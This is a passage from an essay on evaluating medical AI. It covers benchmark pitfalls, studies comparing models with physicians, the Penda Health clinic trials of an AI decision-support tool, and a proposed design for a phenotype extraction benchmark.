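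A badly chosen measure could also encourage unnecessary procedures. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on emergency cases in a simulated record system. In a comparison on 311 cases, the agent requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while physicians requested 38.3%. A model could score 100% on that measure by requesting everything, so a benchmark also has to count unnecessary procedures. Its designers must decide how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed bleed, and hospitals may reasonably disagree about that.

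### Testing claims that models surpass doctors

The *Nature Medicine* comment concerns a stronger claim, that medical AI has become superintelligent. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the comment calls for standardised tests using realistically complex clinical tasks before hospitals deploy such systems.

The supplement lists eight studies that compared models with physicians, and the model alone scored higher in all of them. Most used prepared case descriptions or actors playing patients. In three, the physicians had to consult by text chat, which is not how they normally work. The comparison groups were also mainly generalists, and a model that outperforms primary care doctors on skin conditions might not outperform dermatologists.

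A model's advantage over physicians may shrink on real cases. In experiments by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), o1 scored 89% on written cases about managing patients, compared with 34% for physicians. On 76 real emergency room cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or a close one 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The tasks differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but the emergency room result is better evidence about hospital work.

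A model that outscores doctors may still not help them. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and physicians who could use it scored 76%. Finding out whether patients benefit requires a study of actual care.

### Trials in working clinics

Two large studies of this kind took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it. Most Penda clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

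Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

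These are relative reductions. The tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100, which implies that about 35 in 100 visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. The same calculation gives about 55 in 100 for treatment errors, so the definition of an error must have been broad. The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement could come from better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewers.

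The study also found that clinicians made little use of the tool's advice at first, a problem no benchmark would have revealed. In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then introduced coaching, feedback and a champion in each clinic, and clinicians began to act on the advice more often.

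In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

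This result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and accounting for patients who shared a clinician would widen it. If failures fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors did, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 55,000 patients.

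A 14-day outcome can also miss serious conditions. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One anecdote can't establish a benefit, but if the officer had sent the child home, the harm might have appeared months later, too late for a 14-day outcome to capture it.

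The other limit is that trials are slow. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the trial in March 2025, and the results appeared in summer 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, but the tool in the trial ran on GPT-4o, which Penda had chosen partly for its fast responses. The trial is still good evidence about how clinicians use this kind of tool, but weaker evidence about what a current model would achieve.

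Penda's software has a "shadow mode" that records the alerts a model would have given without showing them to the clinician. A clinic could run a newer model this way and have experts compare its alerts with the old model's before deciding whether another trial is worthwhile. But this can't show whether clinicians would follow the newer model's advice.

### A possible phenotype extraction benchmark

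No phenotype benchmark appears to combine these design choices, but one could be built with existing methods. Several hospitals would contribute real, de-identified notes from patients chosen at random, not by which notes a model gets wrong. The existing set of 116 case reports can distinguish two systems only if their F1 scores differ by about 0.05 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 725 patients (116 × (0.05/0.02)²), or fewer with a paired comparison.

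Two clinical geneticists would code each patient independently using the same HPO release, and a third would settle disagreements, much as Cahoon and colleagues used a third physician for BRIE. For each feature, they would mark the supporting text and record whether the feature appears by name in the note or has to be inferred. If two terms are equally reasonable, such as Insomnia and poor sleep, either would count as correct.

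The geneticists' original lists would also provide a human comparison. Scoring one list against the other gives an F1 score for expert agreement, which is the same whichever list is used as the answer key.

Each model would run once from memory and once with an HPO search tool, with separate scores for named and inferred features. In Larsen and colleagues' experiment, inferred features remained much harder than named ones even with the tool, and a single average would hide that difference. Separate scores would also let the designers retire the test in stages. Once the leading models match the experts on named features, that part could become a minimum requirement while the inferred part is still used to rank models.

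Half the patients would go into a private set, and the hospitals would add new patients each year. If coding one patient takes half an hour, the first two geneticists would need about 725 hours in total, plus time for the third to settle disagreements. Long records would take much longer.

For patients with a confirmed genetic diagnosis, the designers could also pass each model's terms to a program such as Exomiser and record how highly it ranks the right gene.
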